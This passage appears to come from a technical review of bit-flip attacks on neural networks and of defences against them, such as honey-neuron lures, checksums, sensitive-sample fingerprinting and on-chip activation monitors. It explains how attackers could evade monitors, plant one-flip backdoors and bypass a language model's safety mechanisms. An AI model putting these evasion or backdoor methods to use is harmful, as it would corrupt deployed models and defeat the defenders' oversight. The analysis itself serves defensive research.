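The figures may also overstate that effort. The simulated attacker avoided both the honey neurons and the enhanced neurons, on the assumption that attacking enhanced neurons would be slow. But the defender doesn't appear to monitor enhanced neurons, so an oracle attacker has no reason to avoid them. A neuron that was very sensitive before enhancement may still be a better target at half strength than any neuron in the least sensitive layers. An attacker who avoided only the honey neurons would have more bits to choose from and might need far fewer flips.

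The ResNet-20 results also don't fit the stated limit of one flip per page. At one byte per weight, the network's 268,336 weights fill about 66 pages of 4 kilobytes, so an attacker under that limit could make only about 66 flips, far fewer than the 243 reported. Perhaps the simulation dropped the limit for this experiment. If a real attacker faced the limit, the hybrid defence would make the attack on this small network impossible, which is a better result for the defender than the table shows.

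The tables for this experiment don't give the networks' accuracy. This omission matters because the hybrid rescales many more neurons than the standard defence and uses γ = 5 on VGG-16. Doubling the weights of enhanced neurons could also increase a layer's step size, which would make every flip in that layer do more damage.

Nazari and colleagues also tested their defence against an attacker who knew its full configuration. That attacker needed 1.68 times as many flips as on the unprotected model to reduce accuracy by more than 10%. This increase is much smaller than the ones above, but the experiments used different networks and goals, and this attacker could target any parameter.

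### A hidden location compared with a secret key

Cryptographers generally assume that the attacker knows everything about a system except a secret key. The positions of the honey neurons could be seen as such a key, since the defender picks them at random and the expert attacker knows everything else.

An attacker can look for the honey neurons one at a time instead of guessing the whole set. If ResNet-20 has two honey maps in each of its first ten layers, the defender can choose them in about 2⁶⁸ ways, which is too many to try one by one. But those layers have only 179 input maps in total, and the attacker can examine each one separately for unusual activations, small outgoing weights or frequent hits. Finding one honey neuron is useful immediately and may help the attacker find the next, unlike a partly correct guess at a well-designed key, which reveals nothing.

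A key can also stay in protected memory, away from the data it protects, but the honey neurons have to be in the deployed model to attract an attacker. The checking procedure may expose them further, because the artificial input for the checksum has 1s only in the honey maps and so reveals where the decoys are. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can't see the detector at work, but they also assume that the attacker may have stolen the weights through a side channel. A side channel that leaks the weights could conceivably leak this input too.

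Replacing a leaked secret is also harder, because the defender has to plant new honey neurons. Kummer and colleagues warn that changing honeypots while the network is in service can expose them, because an attacker can compare the network before and after the change. Their method chooses the neurons with the largest gradients, which an attacker with similar data could presumably work out. But it relies less on secrecy, because it also checks the weights outside the honeypots.

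Other defences against bit flips use secrets that change while the model is running. *Aegis* (2023) adds small classifiers to a network's hidden layers and picks one at random to answer each query. An attacker who knows this can target all the classifiers, but has to flip more bits. *ObfusBFA* (2025) inserts random dummy operations and randomizes the memory layout, so that a targeted flip lands more or less at random. An attacker who fully understands either method still doesn't know what the next random choice will be, whereas honey neurons stay in the same place until the defender replants them.

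If the weights were stored with authenticated encryption, the defender wouldn't need to hide which ones are protected, because the key is the only secret. Nazari and colleagues note that any flipped bit would become apparent on decryption, but they consider the overhead prohibitive for models with billions of parameters.

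## What happens when the attacker does not follow gradients?

Honey weights attract flips because flipping them raises the loss. All the attackers so far, including the cautious ones, ranked bits by this increase, first using gradients and then trial flips. An attacker who picks bits by some other rule has no reason to prefer honey weights, and under some rules would avoid them.

### Attacking the numbers that stay at high precision

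An 8-bit quantized network stores some small arrays, called high-precision tensors, at more than 8 bits. Each layer multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations and adds the products in a 32-bit running total to avoid overflow. Developers usually store the layer's biases at 32 bits too, because the hardware adds them straight to that total. In language models, the high-precision tensors also include the normalization weights, which rescale activations between layers and are stored in floating point.

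A bit flip can do far more damage in a 32-bit bias than in an 8-bit weight. Suppose each output of a layer is the sum of 576 products of a weight and an input, both between −128 and 127. No product can exceed 16,384, so the sum can't exceed about 9.4 million. Flipping any of the top eight bits of the bias changes the total by at least 2²⁴, or 16.8 million, which is more than the inputs could contribute together. The layer then clips its output to the 8-bit range, so that feature map stays at the top or bottom of the range whatever the image.

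In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Mahmoud Abumandour and colleagues exploit this weakness with an attack called CoarseHammer. They found that flipping one random bit in a high-precision tensor of ResNet-18 lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while flipping one in the 8-bit weights caused a median drop of zero. The attacker therefore doesn't have to look for a particular bit. They need to know the network's structure to choose which tensors to target, but they need no weights, gradients or data. In image and speech networks, they favour the smallest 32-bit tensors and those that several operations share. In language models, they target normalization weights and attention biases.

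Abumandour and colleagues flipped random bits in the target tensors of five image networks, one speech network and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They flipped up to 32 bits per run in the image and speech networks and up to 64 in the language models. Accuracy fell to the level of random guessing in 81.5% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, and the median successful run took at most 24 flips. Four of the smaller networks took two to four flips. Progressive bit search, which uses full knowledge of the weights, needed 6 to 19 flips on the same four.

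Those runs assumed that every chosen bit would flip. On a real server, the attack still brought the median accuracy of all ten models to within 2.2 points of random guessing. Retraining doesn't move the targets, because they depend on how the model is stored and not on the values of its weights. When the team kept fine-tuning the six smaller networks during the attack, every run on four of them still ended at random guessing, as did 92% of runs on ResNet-18 and 44% on ResNet-50.

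Abumandour and colleagues argue that CoarseHammer never needs to flip the bits that NeuroPots guards, but they did not test it against NeuroPots. The argument seems sound because honey weights are 8-bit weights, and a flip in a bias changes none of them. The alarm would not trigger unless a stray flip hit a honey weight or the check included the biases. Among the defences they tested, Ranger, which clips unusually large activations, did not change the success rate. Aegis, which uses randomly chosen classifiers, raised the median number of flips on ResNet-18 from four to six.

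### Checking every high-precision tensor

The defender could respond by checking every high-precision parameter, because there are so few of them. They hold between 0.2% and 9.7% of the parameter bits in the six image and speech networks, and under 0.04% in the four language models. This defense is an inference, and nobody seems to have tested it.

The 9.7% figure is for a speech network with only 22,600 parameters, where it comes to about 2 KB. A standard ResNet-18 has roughly 4,800 biases, or 19 KB, in a model of 11 MB. In a language model with 3.2 billion parameters at about one byte each, 0.04% is 1.3 MB. The defender could keep a protected copy of these tensors and compare it bit by bit with the one in use, without relying on secrecy or on luring the attacker. This would catch every flip that CoarseHammer made in them, and restoring them from the copy would undo the damage.

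The honey-weight checksum might provide some of this coverage with no added overhead. It feeds an artificial input through the layer, and if the defender leaves the bias on, each kernel returns the sum of its honey weights plus its bias. The defender would have to read the 32-bit total before the layer clips it, and layers without honey neurons would still need a separate check.

The low figure for language models leaves out the quantization scales, which are also sensitive. The 8-bit format in these tests stores a 16-bit floating-point scale with every block of 32 weights, and those scales are counted as part of the quantized tensors. A flip in the exponent of a scale changes all 32 weights in its block. Abumandour and colleagues cite an experiment on a hardware accelerator in which the scaling factors of quantized layers were single points of failure. In a model with 3.2 billion parameters,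 the block scales take up about 200 MB, so a defender would need a much larger protected copy to guard them as well.

### Choosing weights by size

An attacker who has no data but can read the weights can rank them by size. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes an attack that sorts the weights in a network's first ten layers by absolute value and flips the sign bits of the largest, without ever running the network. In convolutional networks, the attack flips at most one weight per kernel, because a second flip in the same kernel can partly cancel the first.

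Galil and colleagues report that 43 of 48 ImageNet classifiers lost more than 60% of their accuracy after ten flips, whereas many networks withstood even 100,000 random sign flips. The exact figures are less certain. For ResNet-50, eight flips removed 99.7% of its accuracy in one of their comparisons but 40.8% in another, perhaps because they used differently trained versions.

This attacker is unlikely to target one-shot honey weights, because the defender has divided them by γ and so lowered their rank by size. With γ = 3, a weight of 0.6 becomes 0.2 and ranks below many ordinary weights. Flipping its sign in a floating-point model also does no extra damage, for the same reason that flipping an exponent bit does not.

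A stronger version of the attack does use a gradient, but the lure fails there too. The attacker runs the network once on random noise, computes the gradient g of the summed outputs with respect to each weight w, and scores the weight as

score = |w| + |w·g + ½·w²·g²|

The one-shot method divides w by γ and multiplies g by γ, so w·g and the second term of the attacker's score stay the same. The first term shrinks, so a honey weight always scores lower than it did before planting, even though its gradient is larger. This version of the attack removed 99.4% of ResNet-50's accuracy with one flip.

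Building γ into the incoming weights makes them larger, which should attract an attacker who ranks weights by size. Monitoring both the incoming and outgoing weights might give the defender a lure for this attacker as well as one who follows gradients, though nobody seems to have tried it.

Galil and colleagues report that their attack gets past existing defences. They tested it against DeepNcode, which stores each weight as a longer code that can correct small errors, and a method that scales all the weights up in memory and back down during use. In an appendix, they also attacked a network with one-bit weights, which lost 96.5% of its accuracy after ten flips. They did not test a lure or a checksum, so these results are not direct evidence about honey weights.

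Galil and colleagues' own defence is more relevant. They protected the weights that their rule ranks highest, then attacked with progressive bit search, allowing up to ten flips. With no protection, ResNet-50 lost 94% of its accuracy. With 250 protected weights it lost 39%, and with 250,000, about 1% of the network, it lost 1.3%. They write that protecting 1% nullified the attack on every model, but MobileNet-V2 still lost 44%.

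The result suggests that the large weights in early layers overlap a good deal with the weights a gradient search targets. A defender could so use the largest early-layer weights as canaries, without planting any, and have some chance of detecting both attacks. That chance would be small against an attacker who deliberately avoided large weights.

### Backdoors that need a single flip

The high detection rates for honey weights depend partly on attacks needing several bit flips. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, an attack that needs only one flip to plant a backdoor in a network stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Across four image benchmarks, the backdoor worked on an average of 99.6% of inputs that carried the trigger, and ordinary accuracy fell by 0.06 percentage points.

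The attacker looks in the last layer for a weight that flipping one bit can raise to between 1 and 2, for example from 0.75 to 1.5. The attacker can identify candidates from their bit patterns alone, then tries each flip on ordinary images and discards any that lowers accuracy by more than 0.1%. Only afterwards does the attacker use gradients, to design a trigger that strongly activates the neuron feeding the chosen weight. In an example from Li, Meng and colleagues, the trigger raises that neuron's activation from 0.1 to 10, so the altered weight adds 15 to the score of the attacker's preferred class.

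This attacker's accuracy test should reject honey weights more often than other weights. Every eligible flip leaves the weight between 1 and 2, so the disturbance to ordinary images depends largely on the activation feeding the weight, which the defender has enlarged in honey neurons. Even if the attacker were no less likely to choose a honey weight than any other candidate, it makes only one flip. If honey weights made up 0.5% of the candidates, that flip would have a 0.5% chance of hitting one.

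These results are for full-precision networks, but *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents a one-flip backdoor for quantized models, the kind that NeuroPots protects. The attack also does not use the optimization-based bit search of earlier attacks.

According to *ROBBIN*, such attacks are unreliable in practice. Hammering a memory chip also flips bits that the attacker didn't choose, and a reported success may reflect one lucky outcome on one device. The unwanted flips would help the defender slightly, since each could hit a honey weight. If 20 extra flips landed at random in a model where 0.5% of the weights were honey weights, the defence would detect about one attack in ten.

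### Flips in program code

An attacker can also break a network without changing its parameters. In *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) present FrameFlip, an attack that flips one bit in the code that runs the network. According to Abumandour and colleagues, FrameFlip targets a linear-algebra library that the inference software shares with other programs. Li, Wang and colleagues report that the attack evaded all known defences, generally because those defences protect the model and not the code that runs it.

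Every weight keeps its correct value, so a comparison with a clean copy shows no difference. The honey-weight checksum could conceivably fail to match if the same faulty library computed it incorrectly. The defender would then overwrite undamaged honey weights with identical values, and the network would stay broken. If the mismatch persisted after the repair, that would at least suggest that the fault lay outside the weights.

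BitShield checks code, but only in compiled networks. Abumandour and colleagues point out that a substantial share of networks run in general-purpose software such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or llama.cpp, which BitShield does not cover.

### What attacks on language models need

Some recent attacks on language models still follow gradients. One is PrisonBreak, which Abumandour and colleagues list among the attacks that rank bits by gradient. According to *TFL* (2026), it bypasses a model's safety mechanisms with fewer than 25 bit flips, making the model generate harmful content. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) also uses gradients and usually needs only one flip. By contrast, the attacker in *Invisible Hands* (2025) has no access to the victim's weights, data or gradients.

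| Attack | Victim's weights | Victim's gradients | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrisonBreak | yes | yes | test data |
| SBFA | yes | yes | a few hundred test questions |
| Sign flips by size | yes | no | nothing |
| Invisible Hands | no | no | a public model with the same architecture, and public data |
| CoarseHammer | no | no | the victim's architecture |

A honey neuron's larger activation increases the gradient of any loss, whether the attacker wants wrong answers or harmful ones, so a lure could in principle work on the first two attacks. PrisonBreak may need to flip enough bits that a moderately good lure would catch it.

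SBFA is much harder to catch. It scores each weight by multiplying its gradient by the largest change that one bit flip can make without pushing the weight outside its layer's normal range. It then tries the 100 highest-scoring candidates and keeps the most damaging. In the 16-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, Guo and colleagues found 53 bits that could each push accuracy on a multiple-choice benchmark below chance. The most damaging flip reduced accuracy to zero. A honey weight can't do more damage than that, so even a very strong one could only match the model's natural weak points.

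Guo and colleagues also provide an indirect test of checking every high-precision tensor. They attacked seven 8-bit models on two benchmarks, both with all parameters available and with the floating-point tensors off limits. The second condition roughly matches an attack on a model whose defender guards those tensors. In the best of three runs under that condition, one flip was still enough in 11 of the 14 cases, and the other three took three, five and seven flips. The check would stop an attacker who can aim only at high-precision tensors, but one who has the weights and gradients could usually still break the model with one flip elsewhere.

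*Invisible Hands* (Abumandour et al.) describes an attacker who ranks the weights of a public model with the victim's architecture, then flips the same bits in the victim. If the defender planted honey neurons only in the victim, the attacker doesn't see them, and they don't affect which bits the attacker picks. The paper reports success rates above 90% on three 8-bit language models, including 100% on LLaMA2-7B.

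Ranking weights by size also works on language models, but less dependably. Galil and colleagues reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on 50 mathematics problems from 78% to 0% with two sign flips. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, 30 flips in the first five blocks removed only 2.3% of its accuracy, while 14 flips chosen from all layers removed all of it.

With floating-point weights, an attacker may not need to choose carefully. In the first five blocks of Qwen3-30B-A3B, flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight reduced accuracy to 6%. A lure cannot influence a random choice, so a sentinel would catch such a flip at a rate no higher than its share of the weights.

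### Do "super weights" already act as lures?

Some language models may already contain natural bait. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, study "super weights", single parameters whose removal raises a model's perplexity by orders of magnitude. Yu and colleagues identified these weights in 2025. Setting the published super weights to zero severely degraded all five models tested. In OLMo-7B, for example, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024.

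A single bit flip can have nearly the same effect as removing a super weight. If the super weight is positive and the largest in its group, its 8-bit code is 127, and flipping the top bit changes that to −1, which is almost zero.

Super weights also stay in the same place from one input to the next. In OLMo-1B, Subramanian and colleagues found nine positions that produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 text samples. The next most consistent position did so in 63% of them. Naturally active neurons trapped few flips in the image networks. Liu and colleagues attributed this to activity that changes with the inputs, a problem that super weights seem to avoid.

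It is uncertain whether attackers hit super weights, because no one seems to have compared these weights with the bits that attacks choose. The circumstantial evidence is encouraging. In the models that Subramanian and colleagues examined, most of the largest weights are in the down-projections, the matrices that end each feed-forward layer. Guo and colleagues found many of the critical bits of Llama-3.1-8B in one early down-projection, and the two sign flips that broke Qwen3-30B-A3B were also in down-projections.

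But an attacker would lose little by skipping any super weights in that early matrix. When Guo and colleagues excluded the entire matrix from their search, they still found 18 single bits that could each break the model, mostly in the down-projection of the layer before it.

Finding super weights also takes some work. Subramanian and colleagues zeroed the largest weights in five other models and saw no measurable effect, so a defender can't identify super weights by size alone and has to look for activation spikes. Comparing a few dozen values with a protected copy then takes almost no compute. The check is probably worth doing, but an attacker can look for the same spikes, and for some models the positions are already public.

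## Can a sentinel reveal changes to weights elsewhere in the network?

Checking honey weights gives no information about any other weight. To notice a flip anywhere in the network, a defender can watch what the network computes, since almost any weight can affect the output. For this kind of behavioural sentinel, the defender can test the network on inputs with known correct outputs or monitor its activations on ordinary inputs.

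If an attack reduces a classifier to guessing, almost any test images will reveal it. In a ten-class network that is guessing, each image's label has about a 90% chance of changing, so three images expose the attack 99.9% of the time. Attacks that change few labels are harder to detect. The attack that relabelled hens as geese lowered accuracy on other images by about ten points. If an attack changes the labels of one in ten ordinary images, the defender needs to test 44 ordinary images for a 99% chance of detecting it.

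### Inputs that react to changes in the weights

*Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) describes test images for which the network's output changes much more when its weights change. Each of these "sensitive samples" is a natural image, altered slightly to maximize this change. The method is intended for a customer who uploads a model to a cloud service and can then only send it inputs and read its outputs.

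Write W for the weights, Δw for an unknown change to them, and fᵢ(W, x) for the network's i-th output on input x. Ideally, the customer would choose x to maximize

Σᵢ (fᵢ(W + Δw, x) − fᵢ(W, x))²

but they can't compute this without knowing Δw. For a small change, each difference is roughly the gradient of that output multiplied by Δw. He and colleagues therefore maximize the size of the gradients:

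S(x) = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ(W, x)/∂W‖²

S is the sum of the squared gradients of every output with respect to every weight in W. It is a good substitute on average if Δw is equally likely to point in any direction. A bit flip instead changes one weight by a large amount, and S can be large even if the gradients for that weight are all zero.

The search starts from a natural image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise S. It keeps every pixel between 0 and 255 and limits the total change, so a dishonest service can't easily recognize the test. Each sample took 3.2 seconds to generate.

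Sensitive samples and honey neurons both raise weight gradients by enlarging activations, but a sensitive sample does this for many weights on one input, while honey neurons do it for a few weights on most inputs.

In their experiments, He and colleagues included only the last layer's weights in W, because all the attacks they knew of changed that layer. If the outputs are raw class scores, the gradient for each of these weights is the activation it multiplies, so the search in effect looks for an image that strongly activates the neurons just before the output. Bit-flip attacks, however, can hit any layer. A flip in an early layer may still change the output for a sensitive sample, but the search did not optimize the sample to detect such flips.

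### Covering the inactive neurons

One sample image can't expose every weight change, because some neurons output zero for that image. The weights leading out of those neurons are multiplied by zero, so changing them doesn't affect the network's output.

He and colleagues deal with this by choosing samples that activate different neurons. They generate a pool of 500 sensitive samples and record which neurons each one activates. They first choose the sample that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly add the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered.

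A longer version of the work, *VerIDeep* (2018), gives an example from VGG-Face, a face-recognition network. Ten samples activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons, or 80.5%. Flipping a weight leading out of any of the other 800 would not have changed any of the ten outputs.

### What the samples detected

To check the model, the customer sends the samples and compares the answers with the stored ones. He et al. focused on the hardest case, where the service returns only the most likely class. They counted an attack as detected if at least one label changed. The table shows the percentage of checks that missed the tampering.

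| Tampering | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan that misidentifies anyone wearing certain glasses | 5.93 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Poisoning that makes the model misread stop signs | 12.26 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Poisoning that turns stop signs into a speed limit | 2.20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Compression to lower precision | 48.93 | 15.56 | 4.72 | 0.04 |

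The reported detection rate of over 99.95% therefore takes up to three samples for the first three attacks and eight for compression. To reduce the miss rate for the speed-limit attack to one in 100 million, He and colleagues needed 309 ordinary images but only three sensitive samples. Seeing more of the output also helped. When the service returned its three most likely classes, a single sample exposed the trojan every time.

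Each miss rate is an average over at least 10,000 repetitions, but the repetitions seem to have used different samples on the same tampered model for each attack. The results show how reliably the method detected those four tampered models, and are weaker evidence of how often it would detect a new attack.

None of the four attacks was a bit-flip attack. The closest test, in *VerIDeep*, added random noise to some weights in a one-layer face-recognition network. The samples detected more than 95% of changes when the noise affected 1% of the weights. The 13 flips that broke ResNet-18 changed far fewer, about one weight in 900,000. The 99.95% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the samples detect single bit flips.

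He and colleagues guarantee zero false positives because an unchanged network always gives the same answer to the same input. This guarantee requires the computation to be exactly repeatable. If the service moves to hardware that rounds sums differently, a sample whose top two classes are almost tied could change its label even though the weights are intact. The customer also needs new reference answers after every legitimate update.

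### Inputs near a decision boundary

When a service returns only labels, a test input is most useful if its label is easy to change. *TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) therefore uses "markers", inputs close to a decision boundary, where two classes have equal scores. A small change to the model can move the boundary past a marker and change its label. Its experiments covered trojans, quantization, fine-tuning, compression and watermarking, but not bit flips.

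Fewer queries are needed when each marker is more likely to change label under attack. If an attack has a 50% chance of changing each marker's label, independently of the others, seven markers give a 99% chance of detection, compared with 44 inputs when the chance for each is 10%.

Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, moved the inputs to points where several classes tie. If a change to the model breaks a k-way tie at random, the input keeps its old label with probability 1/k, which is 50% for two classes and 10% for ten. They prove a related result under the assumption that tampering is equally likely to move the boundary in any direction. A bit-flip attacker chooses the direction, so the proof may not apply to these attacks.

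Bai and colleagues tested their method against bit-flip attacks, trojans, poisoning and compression. They report that their test inputs consistently outperformed sensitive samples, and that the method remained effective when an attacker had obtained many of those inputs. But if the bit flips break the network completely, ordinary images would also reveal the attack.

*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches by looking for inputs near a boundary where the scores also change steeply. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) extend this kind of test to language models whose users can't inspect the weights.

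### Monitoring activations during ordinary use

Test inputs reveal tampering only when the defender sends them. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes building a monitor into the chip that runs the network. Hardware counters record statistics of each layer's activations during ordinary use, and a small classifier checks whether they look normal.

The statistics include the mean, the variance and the share of activations close to zero. Others measure how evenly the activations are spread, how extreme the largest ones are and how far the overall pattern has drifted from a stored clean profile. Before deployment, the defender runs clean and deliberately damaged copies of the network and trains the classifier to tell them apart. The defender does not need to retrain the monitored network.

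Rahaman and colleagues report up to 98% detection accuracy on image networks and between 74% and 95% on language models. Detection accuracy presumably means the share of networks, clean and damaged, that were classified correctly. If half the test cases were clean, guessing would score 50%, so the 74% on the language model BERT-Large is fairly weak.

The classifier also detected attacks that were not in its training data. After training on progressive bit search, it was 95.5% accurate on that attack and 93.8% on random flips. It also detected the sign-flip attack of Galil and colleagues, which honey weights do not attract well, with 96% to 97% accuracy on image networks and 82% to 84% on two language models.

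Detection depended on which part of a 32-bit floating-point weight the attacker changed:

| Flipped bit | Detection accuracy | False positives | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Fraction | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

It is odd that the false-positive rate depends on the type of flip, since a false positive occurs on a network with no flips. Perhaps Rahaman and colleagues trained or adjusted a separate detector for each row.

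The results for random flips are also hard to reconcile with this table. The detector was 91.3% accurate for a single random flip and 97.4% accurate for eight, with false-alarm rates of 4.2% and 2.9%. But 23 of the 32 bits in each weight belong to the fraction, so if every bit was equally likely to flip, the table implies an accuracy of about 79% for one flip. The two experiments may have used different settings.

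### What a few per cent of false alarms means

The published algorithm gives a verdict for each input, and a false-alarm rate of 3% would be a problem if it applied to every inference. ResNet-34 took about 13 milliseconds per image in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. At that speed, the algorithm would raise about two false alarms a second on an undamaged network.

The defender could wait for repeated warnings. If false alarms were independent, the chance of ten or more in 20 inferences would be about one in ten billion, while a detector that caught 95% of damaged runs would almost always give at least ten warnings if the network were damaged. But activations depend on the input as well as the weights, so false alarms may come in clusters. A road camera might set off several in a row when it starts to snow. Rahaman and colleagues leave such harmless changes in the inputs to future work.

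### Attackers who try to keep the activations normal

Rahaman and colleagues also tested attackers who knew which statistics the monitor recorded. They used gradients to choose bits and inputs together so that the activations would look normal. The detector was still 94.3% accurate on ResNet-18, where it missed 5.1% of the attacks, and 93.8% accurate on ViT-B, an image transformer, where it missed 5.8%.

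They don't report how much accuracy those attacks removed, so it isn't clear whether an attacker had to do less damage to evade the monitor. As with NeuroPots, the same people designed the defence and the attacks on it.

The paper argues that evasion should be hard in practice because each device sets its alarm threshold from its own clean runs and the monitor can sample the counters at random times. Rowhammer also can't reach the monitor's few kilobytes of data, because they are stored in on-chip memory that isn't DRAM.

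### Locating and repairing the damage

After an alarm, the defender compares each layer's statistics v with their clean values. Rahaman and colleagues call the result the Activation Shift Index. For k statistics, it is

ASI = (1/k) · Σⱼ |vⱼ(now) − vⱼ(clean)| / (vⱼ(clean) + δ)

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The system marks a layer as faulty if its index has risen unusually far above its clean baseline. A flip also disturbs the layers after it, so the layer with the highest index isn't necessarily the damaged one.

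In each marked layer, the repair replaces weights far from the layer's usual mean with that mean. It needs only two stored numbers per layer, the mean and the standard deviation, but it can't restore the original values.

The repair worked well on ordinary attacks against image networks. Fifteen flips reduced ResNet-18 from 69.8% accuracy to 0.1%, and the repair brought it back to 67.4%. But when 100 flips reduced the language model Llama-3.2-1B from 67.3% to 22%, the repair raised it only to 27%. Rahaman and colleagues attribute this to errors building up through the model's many layers.

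Another possible reason is that the network needs some of its extreme weights. Replacing a "super weight" with the mean would do about as much harm as setting it to zero, which wrecked the models that Subramanian and colleagues studied. Sign flips cause a similar problem because they don't change a weight's magnitude, so size doesn't distinguish a flipped weight from undamaged large weights. After 100 sign flips, the repair raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 29.3% to only 46.9%, compared with 93.1% before the attack.

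A false alarm could therefore damage a healthy network if the repair ran automatically. NeuroPots avoids this damage by restoring exact values from a clean copy.

### The cost of the monitor

Rahaman and colleagues estimate that the monitor adds less than 3% to energy use, less than 4% to chip area and about 10% to inference time. With only 20 counters, the added inference time falls to 6.3% and detection accuracy is 93.6%.

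These overheads and the main accuracy figures come from different versions of the classifier. The accuracy figures are for a combination of three machine-learning models running in software on a GPU. The overhead estimates are for a much smaller neural network, with layers of 16, 8 and 4 neurons, designed to fit on the chip. Rahaman and colleagues don't report the small network's accuracy separately, so we don't know how much accuracy the on-chip version would lose. They also estimated the size of the host chip by scaling up an older design.

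### Behavioural sentinels and honey weights compared

| | Honey weights | Sensitive samples | BARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips that can raise an alarm | Those in honey weights | Those that change a sample's output | Those that shift activation statistics |
| Earliest alarm | Next checksum | Next test query | Same inference |
| False alarms | None from an intact model | None if outputs are exactly repeatable | 2–5% in most tests, up to 15% |
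| Location of damage | One small filter | Unknown | One or more layers |
| Repair | Exact, but only for honey weights | Reload the model | Approximate |
| What an attacker needs to know | Which neurons to avoid | The test inputs | The statistics, and ideally the thresholds |

The delay in detecting an attack depends on how often the defender checks. Sending eight sensitive samples after every 10,000 ordinary inputs would add less than 0.1% to the workload, but an attack would go unnoticed for 5,000 inputs on average. At 13 milliseconds each, that is about 65 seconds, roughly as long as DeepHammer took to complete an attack.

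Sensitive samples also need to stay secret. Progressive bit search already tests candidate flips before choosing one, so an attacker who had the samples could reject any flip that changed the labels the model gives them. Unlike honey neurons, the samples can stay outside the model, and the defender can replace leaked ones in seconds.

Behavioural sentinels could catch some attacks that honey weights can't, such as CoarseHammer and FrameFlip. Both make the network give wrong answers, so known test inputs should expose them. Apparently no one has published a test of sensitive samples against either attack.

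### Why silent trojans are hard to notice

*VerIDeep* points out that a model with an ideal trojan, or backdoor, gives the same answer as the original on every input without the trigger. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't construct a test input that tells the two models apart, and using more inputs doesn't help.

Real trojans are usually less precise. The one in the VGG-Face experiment required retraining part of the network, which changed many weights that sensitive samples could detect. A backdoor made with one bit flip, as in OneFlip, leaves much less evidence.

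In the earlier example, OneFlip raised a last-layer weight from 0.75 to 1.5. On an ordinary image, where the neuron feeding that weight had an activation of 0.1, the score of the attacker's preferred class would rise by 0.075. On an image with the trigger, the activation would be 10 and the score would rise by 7.5. The flip would change the label of an ordinary test image only if the attacker's class had already been within 0.075 of the highest score.

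Activation monitoring would provide even less evidence of tampering, because a flip in the last layer leaves the activations of all earlier layers unchanged. The trigger produces an unusually large activation, but it would do the same in an undamaged network. By the time the monitor could notice it, the attacker would already be using the backdoor. The published tests of BARE-AI don't include backdoors.

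Sensitive samples might do better, because they strongly activate the neurons just before the last layer. If a sample raised the affected neuron's activation to 5, the score of the attacker's class would rise by 3.75. A defender who could see the scores would notice this, but one who saw only the winning label would miss it unless the attacker's class had been less than 3.75 behind the winning class.

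## Why not check every weight?

A one-bit backdoor that barely affects the network's outputs still changes a byte in memory. A defender who computes a checksum over all the weights can detect that change without knowing how the attacker chose the bit. The same check could catch sign flips in the largest weights, random flips in exponents, and attacks by someone who knows where every honey neuron is. Checking only sentinels takes less work, but the defender has to guess where flips will land, so the case for sentinels depends on how much more work it takes to check every weight.

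### The price of reading everything

Checking every weight in a separate pass means reading the whole model from memory an extra time. This matters most for a language model serving one user, which reads nearly all its weights to produce each token (a word or part of a word) and spends most of its time on those reads. A separate check before every token would roughly double that time.

The defender can avoid the extra traffic by adding up the weights as the network loads them to process an input. In a convolutional network, this adds little arithmetic because the network already uses each weight in many multiplications. ResNet-18 has 11.7 million weights and does about 1.8 billion multiplications per ImageNet picture, so adding each weight to a running total once means about 0.6% more operations. Li and colleagues simulated their own full check and measured 0.58% more time. A server that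 processes inputs in batches loads and checks each weight once per batch, which further reduces the added work per input.

To check weights this way, the defender must control the code that loads them. On a GPU, that code is often part of a vendor's library, which the defender would have to modify or replace.

A defender who can't do that could run the separate pass less often. DeepHammer made about one flip every five seconds, so a check once a second would usually find the first flip before the attacker made another. Checking a 7 GB model that often on the A6000, whose memory delivers up to 768 GB a second, would use about 1% of the bandwidth. But an attack that needs only one flip would have up to a second to cause harm before the next check.

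### RADAR: two bits for each group of weights

In RADAR, the full check that Li and colleagues designed, the defender divides each layer's weights into groups, adds up the 8-bit codes in each group to get a total M, and stores two bits of the result:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2

S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

Flipping the top bit of one weight changes M by 128, which changes S_B. Two such flips in the same direction change M by 256, which changes S_A. Two flips in opposite directions cancel, and RADAR's scattered groups and secret 16-bit key are meant to address this weakness. Four flips in the same direction also go undetected, because changing M by 512 leaves both S_A and S_B unchanged.

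The check is less reliable for lower bits. Flipping the second-highest bit moves M by 64, which changes S_B only about half the time, and the chance halves again with each lower bit. If every bit is equally likely to flip, RADAR detects only about a quarter of single-bit flips.

Most of the flips it misses do little damage, though. On ResNet-20, an attacker who avoided top bits needed about 30 flips in the second-highest bits to match the effect of ten top-bit flips. If those 30 flips fell in different groups, all would go unnoticed in about one in a billion attacks. The defender can also store a third bit, ⌊M/64⌋ mod 2, to catch any single flip in a second-highest bit.

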